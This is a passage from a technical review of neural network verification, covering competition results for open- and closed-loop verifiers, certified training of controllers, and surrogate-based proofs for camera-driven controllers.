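| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |

SobolBox's developer acknowledges that its "safe" verdicts are not sound, since the tool estimates output ranges from samples. The other tools' errors are more worrying. In a set of 50 problems that each had a hidden counterexample, NeuralSAT declared 12 safe and CORA declared 18 safe. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, but its own team had designed the test.

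On the CIFAR-100 classifiers, NNV declared 190 of 200 problems safe and came first under the strict rule. With the small tolerance, 19 of those verdicts counted as wrong and NNV came last. NNV may have seemed to scale so well because, on large networks, it can use conformal prediction, which gives only a probabilistic guarantee.

### Closed loops: three years with the same problems

Results in the yearly competition for closed loops have changed much less. In *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025) ran five tools on 12 problems carried over from 2024. In 2026, Sasaki and colleagues ran the same tools except NNV on the same 12 problems, and the four tools' verdicts were essentially unchanged. The largest improvement was in the speed of JuliaReach, after its developers rewrote some of its libraries. One double-pendulum proof now takes 14 minutes instead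 of 40.

None of the controllers has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers. Within that range, size does not predict which problems are hard. The table counts hidden neurons and leaves out immrax, which analyses a slightly different loop.

| Problem | Neurons | State variables | Control periods | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart with rotating weight (sigmoid) | 60 | 4 | 10 | 4.7 s | 7.1 s | 0.1 s |
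| Simple car | 500 | 4 | 50 | 8.0 s | 10.5 s | 7.1 s |
| Orientation control | 192 | 6 | 30 | 5.2 s | 3.2 s | 7.2 s |
| Quadrotor | 192 | 12 | 50 | 33 s | 3,466 s | unknown |
| Spacecraft docking | 512 | 4 | 40 | unknown | – | unknown |

The quadrotor and the orientation problem use controllers of the same design, with three hidden layers of 64 neurons and a new command every 0.1 seconds. Yet the quadrotor was much harder for all three tools. It has twice as many state variables, runs for longer, and has starting ranges 80 times as wide.

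The tools differed widely on the quadrotor. CROWN-Reach needed 1,024 pieces to cover the full starting range, while JuliaReach could prove safety only from starting ranges a hundredth of the full width. If JuliaReach needed pieces that small everywhere, covering the six variables that vary at the start would take 100^6 pieces, or a trillion, which would take about 300,000 years at ten seconds each.

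CORA isn't always the strongest tool. It returned "unknown" for the double pendulum that CROWN-Reach proved safe in 67 seconds. When one of these three tools left a full problem open, another settled it, except for the docking spacecraft and a cart that balances a pole. This suggests the limit is in the solvers, since a limit in the problem would stop all of them.

### The two problems that resist

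The docking spacecraft has four state variables and linear equations of motion, so it ought to be easy. Sasaki and colleagues blame the specification, the only one of its kind in the competition. If d is the distance to the target in metres, the speed must satisfy

speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054·d

Both sides of this inequality contain square roots of sums of squares, so it is harder to check against a computed set than a limit on one variable is.

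But the problem's narrow safety margin may also be a cause. The spacecraft may start as close as 99 metres from the target, where the speed limit is 0.403 m/s, and as fast as 0.396 m/s, which leaves a margin of 0.007 m/s. If it coasted inwards from that distance at that speed, it would break the limit after about 11 seconds, so the proof must show that the network slows it down in time. An over-approximation that adds 2% to the speed uses up the whole margin.

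JuliaReach proved the same specification in seven seconds after its developers halved the range of starting speeds. The fastest starting speed was then 0.198 m/s, which left a margin of about 0.2 m/s. The problem still contained the square roots, so they cannot be the whole explanation. A thin margin and a wide starting set seem to matter at least as much.

The cart with a pole also has only four state variables. Its controller issues a new command every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, or 500 control periods. From the eighth second on, the position, the angle and the rate of turn must all stay within 0.001 of zero. CORA proved this only after its developers cut each starting range to 40% of its width, which leaves 2.6% of the original starting set. None of the other tools proved it at all.

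Sasaki and colleagues suspect that the frequent control steps are the cause. Suppose the verifier's approximation widens the set by 1% in every period, on top of any change the real loop causes. The set is 1.6 times too wide after 50 periods, and a proof may still be possible, but it is 145 times too wide after 500. The controller has to shrink the starting ranges by a factor of 100, and an error that large would cancel all of the shrinkage.

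### What makes the work grow

These cases involve several causes of growth, and a better solver would affect each of them differently.

**Network size** matters because larger networks can have more unstable neurons, each of which can double the number of cases to check. This is rarely the bottleneck in current closed-loop problems. For example, only seven of the 500 neurons in the simple car's controller were unstable when CLIPPER first analysed it.

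**State dimension** matters whenever the verifier has to divide the state space. With four cells per dimension, a machine with twelve state variables needs

4^12 = 16,777,216 cells

CROWN-Reach averaged 3.4 seconds per piece on the quadrotor, so this many pieces would take 1.8 years. Two quadrotors flying together have 24 state variables, and the resulting 4^24 pieces, about 280 trillion, would take 30 million years. Faster hardware cannot make up for growth like this. But a verifier seldom has to divide every dimension. CROWN-Reach cut three of the quadrotor's starting ranges into eight, cut one in half and left the others whole. The exponent is the number of dimensions that need cutting, and describing the sets more precisely reduces that number.

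The approximation error compounds over successive **control periods**, as with the cart and pole. Encoding every period exactly would avoid this error but multiply the unstable neurons. A network with 20 unstable neurons per period would have 1,000 over 50 periods.

**The specification** determines how much error a proof can tolerate. The simple car reaches its goal only at the end of the ten seconds allowed, so JuliaReach had to split the starting set into 21 pieces to get a precise enough result. Extending the deadline by half a second might have made the proof much easier without changing the car or its network.

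A person's choices also multiply the cases a tool must check. In one competition problem, a pilot follows advice to climb or descend and can often choose among three accelerations every second, which allows up to 3^10 = 59,049 sequences over ten seconds. The organisers let the tools assume that the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, or always the worst. For one starting climb rate, CORA proved the aircraft safe with the middle choice and found a violation with the worst one. The "verified" results therefore apply to a pilot with fewer choices than the original problem allows.

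### The distance to networks in use

The docking controller, among the largest in the competition, has about 68,000 parameters. *OpenVLA*, a robot controller that Kim, Pertsch and colleagues released in 2024, has 7 billion, about 100,000 times as many. It turns camera images and written instructions into movements of a robot arm. VGG-16, the largest network in the open-loop competitions, has a fiftieth as many parameters as OpenVLA, and the proofs about it cover small changes to single photographs.

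No plausible improvement in today's methods would close a gap like that for a proof about the whole control loop. Such a proof may still be possible, because parameter count has turned out to predict difficulty poorly. But it would also require a specification for the model and a description of everything its camera might see, whereas the competition problems come with both, written in a few lines of mathematics.

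### What would settle the dispute

The controllers in the closed-loop competition are too small to show where the limit is. Sasaki and colleagues call for larger networks, richer plants and harder specifications. The most useful addition would be a series of problems that changes one thing at a time. Engineers could train controllers with 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 neurons to imitate the same control law for the same car, so that the motion hardly changes. If proof times rose steeply for every tool, network size would be a real barrier. If they depended on the number of unstable neurons instead, training and better relaxations could still raise the limit. A second series could keep the controller and add cars to the road, and a third could shorten the control period.

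Experiments like these would still compare only existing solvers. To show that the limit lies in the problem, someone would have to prove that, whatever the method, the shortest safety proofs for some realistic family of controllers grow exponentially. If tools wrote out their proofs, researchers could at least measure the length of known proofs, and Kaulen and colleagues name such written proofs as a long-term goal for the open-loop competition. For now, the theorems rule out a verifier that is fast on every network, and the results show that different verifiers have very different limits on the same machine.

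## Does ordinary training leave a controller unprovable?

The competition results in the previous section compare different verifiers on the same controller. Judging the effect of training requires comparing two controllers that differ only in how they were trained, using the same task, verifier and specification. Such comparisons are rare because most competition problems come with a single controller, and researchers who propose a training method usually pick their own machine and region of states.

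Ordinary training here means training on individual states, with nothing in the loss to make a proof easier. Unless the controller is safe, a failed proof is not evidence that such training produces unprovable controllers.

### Two controllers for one robot

The competition includes one pair of controllers made for this purpose, for the robot that has six seconds to drive around a square obstacle. Sasaki and colleagues describe both as networks with two hidden layers of 64 ReLU neurons that output a new command every 0.2 seconds. The standard controller was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and the robust one with set-based reinforcement learning.

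The table combines their continuous-time results with the discrete-time results of Akinwande and colleagues.

| Tool | Time model | Standard controller | Robust controller | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | continuous | 412 s | 2.3 s | 181 |
| CROWN-Reach | continuous | 135 s | 22 s | 6 |
| JuliaReach | continuous | no proof | 7.6 s | – |
| immrax | continuous | no result reported | 33 s | – |
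| CORA | discrete | 265 s | 7.4 s | 36 |
| CLIPPER | discrete | 865 s | 106 s | 8 |

In discrete time, immrax and CROWN-Reach could not prove either controller safe.

The standard controller was safe and could be proved safe, but the proof took 6 to 181 times as long as for the robust one. With only JuliaReach, it was unprovable in practice. The choice of tool also mattered, though for CORA it mattered less than the training. CROWN-Reach was three times faster than CORA on the standard controller and ten times slower on the robust one.

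Much of the extra time went into splitting the set of starting positions. CROWN-Reach split it into 640 pieces for the standard controller and 25 for the robust one. CORA could verify the standard controller only by splitting the set repeatedly.

A small difference in how sharply a controller reacts could explain a large difference in splitting. Suppose a state variable x changes by 0.2 times the command in each control period, and the command changes by k for each unit of change in x. A verifier that bounded x and the command separately would multiply the width of its range for x by 1 + 0.2k every period. Over the robot's 30 periods, that range would grow 17-fold for k = 0.5 and 237-fold for k = 1. Real verifiers keep much of the link between state and command, so the effect is smaller, but a sharper controller still makes their ranges grow faster.

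If this explanation is right, training on sets helped mainly by changing how the robot moves. Akinwande and colleagues' results also suggest this. CLIPPER split only states, not neurons, for both controllers, so the robust controller was probably not easier to verify because it had fewer unstable neurons.

The comparison is also limited because the two controllers may take different paths, and the robust one may simply pass the obstacle at a greater distance. Sasaki and colleagues don't report how much reward either controller earns, so their results don't show whether the controller that was easier to verify also performs worse. They also test only one task and one small network of each kind, and another training run with different random starting weights might give quite different times.

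The competition has a second pair of controllers whose names invite the same comparison, but they do not support it. The problem is a double pendulum, and the controllers carry the labels "more robust" and "less robust". All three tools that tried the "more robust" controller proved it unsafe, while CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved the "less robust" one safe. This looks like evidence against robust training until one reads the specifications:

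| Controller | Permitted range of all four variables | Duration | Control period |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Less robust" | −1.7 to 2 | 1 s | 0.05 s |
| "More robust" | −1.5 to 1.5 | 0.4 s | 0.02 s |

Both controllers start with every variable between 1.0 and 1.3. At the top of that range, the "less robust" controller is 0.7 below its upper limit and the "more robust" one is 0.2 below its own. The different verdicts may be due entirely to these different limits.

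### Unsafe controllers and their repair

Sometimes a proof fails because the controller is unsafe. The clearest example is Teuber and colleagues' cruise controller. They repaired it by starting some of the training runs where the verifier had found violations, while still using ordinary reinforcement learning.

That repair took two rounds on a small network, and how often the approach works is unknown. The airplane controller in the competition is also unsafe, and Sasaki and colleagues report no attempt to retrain it. The competition keeps its networks fixed so that results are comparable from year to year, so it is a poor place to look for repairs.

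*Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024) describes a training condition that produced controllers that could not be verified with their Lyapunov functions. The condition, from an earlier formulation, required the Lyapunov function V to decrease everywhere in a box of states, but a gradient search could always find violations during training. One likely reason is that some states near the edge of the box cannot satisfy the condition. The new formulation requires V to decrease only where it is below a chosen level. With this change, the researchers proved stability for a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, including a version that estimates its state from laser range measurements.

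### Certified against counterexample-guided training

That work used counterexample-guided training. In their May 2026 tutorial, Li and colleagues use it as the baseline for a fivefold speed-up on the planar quadrotor, which they credit to certified training.

The comparison comes from *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, by Zhouxing Shi and three colleagues. Its current version reports much larger gains of 80 times for the quadrotor with full knowledge of its state and 11 times for the one with the laser sensor. The tutorial's figure probably comes from an earlier version of the paper.

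Shi and colleagues used the same machines, network designs and verifier (α,β-CROWN) as the earlier work. Their one change to the verification was to start the verifier from the boxes left over from certified training instead of from a single large box. The table shows the effect of the training separately from the effect of these starting boxes. Total time covers training and proof.

| System | Proof, counterexample-guided | Proof, certified | Proof, certified with head start | Total, counterexample-guided | Total, certified with head start |
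|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 33 s | 12 s | 1.8 s | 8.9 min | 1.7 min |
| Pendulum, only angle measured | 94 s | 49 s | 5.3 s | 8.8 min | 11.9 min |
| Vehicle following a path | 39 s | 19 s | 3.0 s | 13.1 min | 3.4 min |
| Planar quadrotor | 1.1 h | 144 s | 49 s | 1.2 h | 1.5 h |
| Planar quadrotor, laser sensor | 8.9 h | over 12 h | 0.8 h | 9.0 h | 2.8 h |

When the verifier was used in the same way for both models, certified training made the first quadrotor about 27 times faster to verify, rather than 80. For the quadrotor with the laser sensor, the certified model's proof did not finish within 12 hours, whereas the counterexample-guided model's took 8.9. But the certified regions were also 16 times larger by volume for the first quadrotor and 164 times larger for the second. Since these volumes are in six and eight dimensions, the regions were about 1.6 and 1.9 times as wide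 in each direction. The proof times don't reflect this improvement, so they understate what certified training achieved.

Certified training has a less consistent advantage when training and proof times are added together, but it still saved time on three of the five systems, including the hardest one. For the first quadrotor, training time rose from 8 minutes to an hour and a half, which used up all the time saved on the proof. Most of the training time is spent on the boxes, whose number grew from 46,336 to 29 million as training went on.

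*Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* trained its controllers without using the verifier's bounds, and the table shows that α,β-CROWN still proved all five. The paper used counterexample-guided training, which differs from ordinary training because it searches for violations and trains a certificate along with the controller. But a controller evidently does not need training on bounds to be provable, at least when it is as small as these, which have only eight neurons in each hidden layer.

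### Training for stable neurons

Researchers working on image classifiers had already argued for changing the training, and their experiments were better controlled. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, kept the network design and the exact solver fixed and changed the training one step at a time.

"Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability" starts with a digit classifier trained on adversarial examples. With a limit of one hour per image, the solver proved robustness for only 19 of the first 100 test images. The researchers then penalised large weights, set very small weights to zero, and removed the ReLU from neurons that were almost always on or almost always off, meaning in the same state for more than 90% of the training images. None of these steps uses bounds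 computed by a verifier. After these changes, the solver proved robustness for 91.6% of the 10,000 test images with a limit of two minutes each, and accuracy on unaltered images fell from 99.17% to 98.94%.

Next they addressed unstable neurons directly. If a neuron's input lies between l and u, they add this term to the loss:

−tanh(1 + u·l)

For a neuron that is always on, with l = 1 and u = 3, the product is 3 and the term is close to −1. For an unstable neuron with l = −2 and u = 2, the product is −4 and the term is close to +1. Training therefore pushes both limits to the same side of zero. The limits come from interval arithmetic, which is fast and never classifies an unstable neuron as stable.

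Of two digit classifiers that differed only in the weight of this term, the one with the term had 16% as many unstable neurons and was 65 times faster to verify, but was one percentage point less accurate. With smaller weights that reduced accuracy by less than half a point, verification was 4 to 13 times faster.

These are the strongest results in favour of changing the training, but they were obtained with weaker verifiers. Dathathri and colleagues later verified far more images on an unchanged network by improving only the relaxation, so weak solvers caused part of the problem that seemed in 2018 to come from training.

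It is also unclear how far the results apply to controllers, because stable neurons do little to reduce the error that comes from the plant.

Later researchers mostly moved from stabilising neurons to training on the bounds themselves. Xiao and colleagues already mention one such method, by Sven Gowal and colleagues, who trained with interval bounds and then verified with an exact solver. The certified training of controllers grew out of this work.

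Xiao and colleagues also describe a weakness of training for a particular verifier. One group found that its verification method worked much less well on networks trained for another group's method, and vice versa. Something similar may have happened with the navigation robot, where CORA benefited far more than the other tools, since the group that develops CORA also developed the training on sets. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the other verifiers work differently and still gained a factor of 6 to 8.

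### The price in accuracy

Training networks to be easier to verify reduced accuracy much more on small colour photographs than on digits. Xiao and colleagues compared their networks with two methods that train on guaranteed bounds, one by Eric Wong and colleagues and the other by Matthew Mirman and colleagues. The table gives percentages for the larger of the two pixel changes they tested. "Withstood attack" means that a gradient search failed to find a harmful change.

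| Training | Correct on unaltered images | Withstood attack | Proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples, sparse weights | 50.7 | 31.3 | 7.1 |
| The same, with the stability term | 40.5 | 26.8 | 20.3 |
| Wong and colleagues | 28.7 | – | 21.8 |
| Mirman and colleagues | 54.2 | 40.0 | 35.2 |

The stability term nearly tripled the share of images for which the network's robustness could be proved, but the network made more mistakes on normal images and withstood fewer attacks, so it probably became less robust overall. A safety engineer may still prefer it, because a proof stays valid even if someone later finds a stronger attack.

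The last row shows that the trade-off between accuracy and provability is not fixed. Mirman and colleagues' network did better in every column, although they tested a slightly smaller pixel change and only 500 images. A large loss of accuracy may therefore come more from a particular training method than from provability in general.

For controllers, the corresponding loss would be in reward, but there is little data on this. Shi and colleagues report regions and times but not how smoothly or efficiently their controllers bring the machine to its target. A controller can be stable over a large region and still be slow or waste energy. The larger certified regions show that certified training did not make these controllers worse at stability, the only property the proof covers.

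### Network size and tuning

Training for provability also favours small networks. Xiao and colleagues trained a larger network with the stability term in five settings. It withstood more attacks than the smaller network in all five, but the solver proved fewer images robust in four of them. The largest drop was for a digit classifier, from 81% of images to 60%. This may be partly because the larger networks were trained with looser interval bounds, as the better ones needed too much memory.

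A developer who wants a proof is therefore tempted to choose the network that performs worse. Better solvers should reduce this temptation, but Konstantin Kaulen found timeouts on a wider classifier in 2026, which suggests that it can persist.

The amount of tuning depends on the method. Xiao and colleagues had to search for a suitable weight on the stability term in every setting, and they warn that too large a weight can reduce both accuracy and the share of images proved. Shi and colleagues tuned one parameter per machine, the fraction of the box that the certified region should fill. In this respect certified training was simpler than the method it replaced, which needed a conventional controller to suggest which states belonged in the region. But while their target was between 60% and 90% for the smallest machines, they had to lower it to 10% for the others.

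### When tighter bounds train worse

In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Nikola Jovanović and colleagues found that, surprisingly, networks trained with simple interval bounds often ended up with more provable robustness than networks trained with tighter bounds. They traced the problem to the loss, which can jump or vary erratically as the weights change when it is computed with a tighter method.

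A single neuron is enough to produce such a jump. Let

y = −ReLU(x + c), for x between −1 and 1

and suppose the requirement is that y is never positive. This is true for every c. To bound y from above, CROWN replaces the ReLU with a lower line of slope 0 or 1. Its fixed rule picks slope 1 if the neuron's input range extends further above zero than below, and slope 0 otherwise.

- For c = −0.01, the input lies between −1.01 and 0.99. The rule picks slope 0, and the bound is y ≤ 0, which proves the requirement.
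- For c = 0.01, the input lies between −0.99 and 1.01. The rule picks slope 1, and the bound is y ≤ −(x + 0.01), which reaches 0.99 at x = −1.

A tiny change in one weight raised the certified loss from 0 to 0.99, although the network hardly changed. Gradient descent cannot detect this jump in advance, because the gradient to the left of it is zero. Interval arithmetic gives a bound of 0 on both sides. In deep networks, interval bounds are usually much looser than CROWN bounds, but they change gradually as the weights change, so training can optimize them.

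In practice, researchers compromise. Shi and colleagues train with interval bounds for the hidden layers and CROWN for the rest, then leave the final proof to the full verifier. Stefan Balauca and colleagues have since shown that averaging the loss over small random changes to the weights smooths out its jumps. They also showed that, with this smoothing, training with tighter bounds can produce better networks than the usual methods in many settings.

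The paradox should matter less for controllers than for image classifiers, because training on millions of small boxes leaves most neurons stable within each box, and a stable neuron needs no approximation under either method. Nobody seems to have tested this, and it would not hold for machines with too many state variables to divide the state space so finely.

### A fairer experiment

The organisers could expand the navigation pair into a proper experiment with modest resources. They could train 20 controllers with each method, all with the same design and computing budget, and publish the reward each one earns. They could then search for violations and remove any controller found to be unsafe, so that a failed proof would count against a method only if the controller appeared to be safe. At least three verifiers should then try to prove the remaining controllers safe, because a single tool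 might work better on controllers trained with one of the methods.

Another test would show whether the network or the robot's motion makes verification hard. Engineers could train a second network to copy the standard navigation controller's commands as closely as possible, with a penalty for loose bounds, so that the robot would drive almost the same path. If the copy took seconds to verify, the difficulty would lie in the original network's internal form. If it took as long as the original, the difficulty would lie in the path itself, and only a change in behaviour or a better analysis of the plant would help.

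Both tests should include wider networks and longer drives. If ordinary training kept making proofs about ten times slower at every size, faster solvers could make up for it, as they have for larger slowdowns before. But if the slowdown doubled with every ten control periods, a drive of 100 periods would take a thousand times longer to verify, and developers would have to change the training.

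## Can a camera be included in the proof?

Most of the controllers discussed so far receive numbers, such as a distance or a speed. A controller that steers by camera receives an image, and no equation gives all the images a camera might produce from a given position. A picture of a runway taken three metres left of the centreline depends on the time of day, the weather and the skid marks on the tarmac. Cai, Fan and Bak, in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Control Systems* (2025), point out that even a simple requirement is hard to formalise. For example, stating mathematically that "the network recognises every image of a car five metres ahead" requires a definition of that set of images.

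A set containing every possible image would be well defined but useless. An image of 8 by 16 grey pixels with 256 brightness levels has about 10^308 versions. These include pictures of the runway from every other position, so a verifier could not rule out any command in any state. Most proofs about image classifiers allow only small changes to the pixels of one photograph. That set is too narrow here, because a slight turn of the camera can change every pixel (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025, *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*).

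A proof that includes a camera therefore depends on an assumption about which images, or which errors in reading them, can occur.

### A generative network in place of the camera

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Sydney Katz, Anthony Corso and colleagues (2021) replaced the camera with a generative neural network that produces the images. A generative model used this way is called a perception surrogate. (Guy Katz, who developed the Reluplex verifier, is a different researcher.)

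Their example is an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s, with a camera on its wing. The state consists of the distance p from the runway's centreline, in metres, and the heading error θ, in degrees. A network estimates both from the image, and a fixed formula turns the estimates into a steering angle:

φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

The surrogate is a generative adversarial network, or GAN. One network is trained to generate images that a second network, trained alongside it, cannot distinguish from genuine ones. The generating network receives p, θ and two extra numbers called latent variables, which account for differences between images taken in the same state, such as whether a dash of the centreline is in view. The training images were 10,000 views from the flight simulator X-Plane, reduced to 8 by 16 grey pixels.

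Once the GAN's output feeds the controller's input, the two form a single network with only four inputs:

state and latent variables → image → estimates of p and θ → steering angle

Existing verifiers can handle such a network. Katz and colleagues simplified the generator into a small ReLU network, divided the states into 16,384 cells, and bounded the steering angle for each cell over all permitted latent values. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway wherever on it the aircraft starts, if the heading error is reasonably small. If it starts within 10 metres and 10 degrees of the centreline, it settles near the centre within 16 seconds.

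The proof assumes that the generator can produce every image the camera would take. To test this, Sydney Katz and colleagues used a verifier to find, for each training image, the closest image the generator could produce. These generally looked right, and the worst mismatch was a slight shift in the angle of the runway's edge line. But an exact match is very unlikely, so strictly speaking the proof may not cover even the training images. The researchers also narrowed the range of the generator's latent inputs from ±1 to ±0.8, because it produced odd artefacts near the ends of the wider range. All the images show one 200-metre stretch of a simulated runway. The researchers left other weather and times of day for future work.

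### Following several control periods at once

Cai and colleagues also used a surrogate, but worked on tightening the proof's bounds. The earlier method bounds the steering angle separately from the state, which loses the link between them. It also rounds the result outwards to whole cells after every step. Cai and colleagues keep the link by adding the aircraft's motion to the combined network. They also join several control periods into one larger network, so they round less often.

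On the taxiing problem, the set in which the aircraft finally settles covers 661 cells with the earlier method. Adding the motion reduces it to 383, and joining two periods reduces it to 240. The longer preprint, *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), lists 51 hours of computing for single periods and 3,955 for pairs.

In the second problem, a car must stop before it hits a stationary vehicle. One network estimates the distance from 32-by-32-pixel images, and another turns the distance and speed into a braking command 20 times a second. A grid of 10,000 cells covers distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 m/s.

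When it analysed one period at a time, the method could not prove any cell safe, not even the one for a car almost 60 metres away and moving at less than 0.3 m/s. Such a car covers at most 1.5 centimetres per period, but if it crosses the edge of its cell, the verifier must allow for every position in the next cell, which is 60 centimetres wide. The car can therefore advance at 12 m/s in the verifier's calculation. Rounding also restores the car's speed, since one period without braking removes only 0.13 m/s from a cell that spans 0.3 m/s, so the computed car never stops. Two periods remove 0.25 m/s and light braking removes the rest, which is probably why joining two periods was enough to prove this cell safe.

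A longer control period helps for the same reason. The table shows how many cells were in each category when Cai and colleagues joined three periods.

| Controller | Commands per second | Unsafe start found | Proved safe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey images, convolutional | 20 | 3,463 | 2,669 | 3,868 |
| Grey images, convolutional | 10 | 3,521 | 5,739 | 740 |
| Grey images, convolutional | 5 | 3,617 | 6,035 | 348 |
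| Colour images, transformer | 10 | 3,517 | 5,707 | 776 |

A controller that reacts more slowly is slightly less safe but much easier to verify, so an engineer who picked the control rate with the most proved cells would get the least safe of the three.

For each distance, these proofs cover little more than a single image. The generator has four latent variables, and training draws each from a standard normal distribution, which mostly gives values between −2 and 2. The proofs cover only values between −0.01 and 0.01, and all four variables fall in that range about four times in a billion draws.

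### A world model with physical conditions

A GAN's latent variables have no physical meaning, so nobody can say which weather or lighting a range such as ±0.01 represents. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) uses physical quantities as the latent variables instead. Its world model, a network trained to generate images of what a camera would see, takes as input the state and, in the colour version of the braking problem, the height of the sun, from 0 to 90 degrees.

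The state determines the layout of the scene, and the sun's height then adjusts its appearance. If h is one channel of the nearly finished picture and z is the sun's height, the model computes

(1 + γ(z))·h + β(z)

where γ and β are linear functions learned in training. This brightens, darkens or tints the channel without moving anything in it. Verifiers can bound every operation in the model, and the model has only 28,591 parameters. Training it took about 30 seconds on recordings from the driving simulator CARLA.

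The proof allows the sun's height to change freely at every control period, although it stayed fixed throughout each recorded drive. This makes the proof harder than it needs to be, but it also means the proof covers drives in which the light changes.

#### The sequence of analyses

Akinwande and colleagues process each cell with a series of methods:

1. Simulate thousands of random starts and latent values. A crash marks the whole cell as unsafe.
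2. Compute reachable sets forward in time.
3. Tighten the bounds by adjusting their slopes, and split the cell into up to 36 pieces, or 144 for three cells of the grey problem.
4. Analyse several control periods as one network, as Cai and colleagues did.
5. Work backwards from the collision, and check that the last forward set cannot lead to one.

They ran this sequence on the original grey GAN and on their own colour world model, both at 20 commands a second. The table shows how many cells each method decided.

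| Method | Grey images, GAN | Colour images, world model |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation (unsafe) | 3,464 | 3,498 |
| Forward sets | 2,208 | 305 |
| Tightening and splitting | 551 | 156 |
| Several periods as one network | 3 | 0 |
| Backward analysis | 3,774 | 4,216 |
| Undecided | 0 | 1,825 |

Akinwande and colleagues settled every cell of the grey problem, including the 38% that had been open. Backward analysis decided most of the safe cells. Joining control periods had produced all of the earlier proofs at this rate, but here it decided only three, and the team does not yet know why it contributed so little.

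Most of the unsafe cells are weak evidence about the controller. Simulation marked about 35% of the cells as unsafe, but by the problem's equations, even full braking fails to stop a car that starts in about 32% of the states on the grid. Near the boundary, one unsafe starting state is enough to mark a whole cell as unsafe.

On the colour problem, the procedure settled just over 80% of the cells, counting the unsafe ones. Of the 6,502 cells where simulation found no crash, it proved that 72% are safe. Nearly all the undecided cells are ones the procedure has not reached yet. They may be harder than the rest, as the computation needed for the grey problem suggests.

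#### What the proofs cost

The grey problem took 1,043 GPU-hours (hours on one graphics processor). The first 80% of the cells took 160 of those hours, and the last 20% took about 880. The colour problem has taken 550 so far, and Akinwande and colleagues estimate a total of about 3,600 if its hours follow the same pattern. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* lists 374 hours for the grey problem and 3,609 for the colour one, but those runs used a mixture of machines and, at least for the grey problem, only 10 commands a second.

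These are large amounts of computing for a single controller, a machine with two state variables and a 32-by-32 image.

#### How far the colour result goes

Cai and colleagues had already settled 92% of the colour problem at 10 commands a second. Akinwande and colleagues call the problem previously unsolved, which is true at 20 commands a second. The two results also use different networks. Cai and colleagues kept a large GAN and read distances with an attention-based network, a design related to the transformers in language models. At 20 commands a second, that GAN does not fit in the memory of the processor Akinwande and colleagues used. They replaced it with the world model and read distances with a convolutional network.

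They also measured what the second change saved by counting how many cells they could prove for three distance-reading networks, with the same world model and a limit of 10 GPU-hours.

| Network | Parameters | Cells proved | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 120 | 0.38 m |
| Attention, small | 112,000 | 55 | 0.38 m |
| Attention, original size | 1.73 million | 10 | 0.17 m |

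The most accurate network was the hardest to verify, a trade-off that Xiao and colleagues also found with image classifiers.

The colour result is stronger than the complete grey one in one respect. It covers every height of the sun from the horizon to directly overhead, while the grey proofs are limited to the GAN's tiny latent range. Neither result covers rain, fog, other traffic or a different kind of obstacle.

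To check the world model, Akinwande and colleagues compared its images with simulator frames from drives not used in its training. On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, its typical error per pixel was 0.12, compared with 0.19 for the GAN. The world model had some advantage in this comparison because it received each frame's actual sun height, while the GAN had no equivalent input. An error of 0.12 is still large, and nobody has proved how much it can change the braking command. Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee connects the surrogate to the camera, and they have not yet trained a surrogate on images from a real camera.

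### A surrogate without latent variables

Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems* that latent variables do more harm than good. These variables are meant to vary a generator's images, but a proof needs the image that belongs to a particular state. In one test problem, when a verifier bounds the GAN's images over a range of latent values, the pendulum smears across pixels that should be background, which enlarges the computed sets of states.

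Their world model generates exactly one image for each state. Its training penalises differences between the pixels of the generated image and the original, and between the controller's commands on the two images. The second penalty pushes the model to be accurate in the parts of the image that affect how the machine is controlled.

The model omits everything in the scene that can change while the state stays the same, such as lighting, weather and shadows. This loses nothing on their test problems, which are simple simulated scenes where the state determines the whole image. On a road, the proof would cover only one lighting condition, which might not be realistic. Akinwande and colleagues raise this objection and use physical latent variables to try to keep the variation without the smearing.

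Geng and colleagues connected the proof to the original images more closely than the other surrogate papers did. They ran the machine twice from each of many random starts, once with the original images from the simulator and once with the model's images, and recorded the largest gap between the two runs. From these gaps, conformal prediction gives an upper limit on the gap in a new run, which holds with 95% probability. If the final reachable set still lies inside the goal after they widen it by this limit, the machine probably reaches the goal with the original images too.

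The widening can make a proof much harder. The table shows the share of successful cells that the method could still prove.

| Problem | Without the widening | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Car climbing a hill | 96% | 94% |
| Pendulum | 93% | 65% |
| Cart balancing a pole | 85% | 13% |

For the cart, the error limit was 0.093, which is 5.3 degrees when applied to the pole's angle in radians. The goal allows only 12 degrees on either side. The limit is the sum of the errors in all the state variables, but the full sum is applied to each one, so a separate limit for each variable would probably be tighter.

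The "real" system in this test is still a simulator, and the 95% applies to starting states drawn at random from the same distribution. A later version of the paper leaves the statistical link to future work and says its certificates hold only for the surrogate. It also measures the sources of looseness in the computed sets. On average, the image model and controller together caused 67% to 78% of it, depending on the machine, and the plant's equations of motion caused the rest. For the controllers without cameras that CLIPPER verified, the plant was often the main source.

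### Exact bounds on a drawn scene

Estornell and colleagues object that a learned surrogate may leave out images the camera can produce, and the computed sets would then miss some reachable states. They work from the rules for rendering the scene instead of learning a surrogate.

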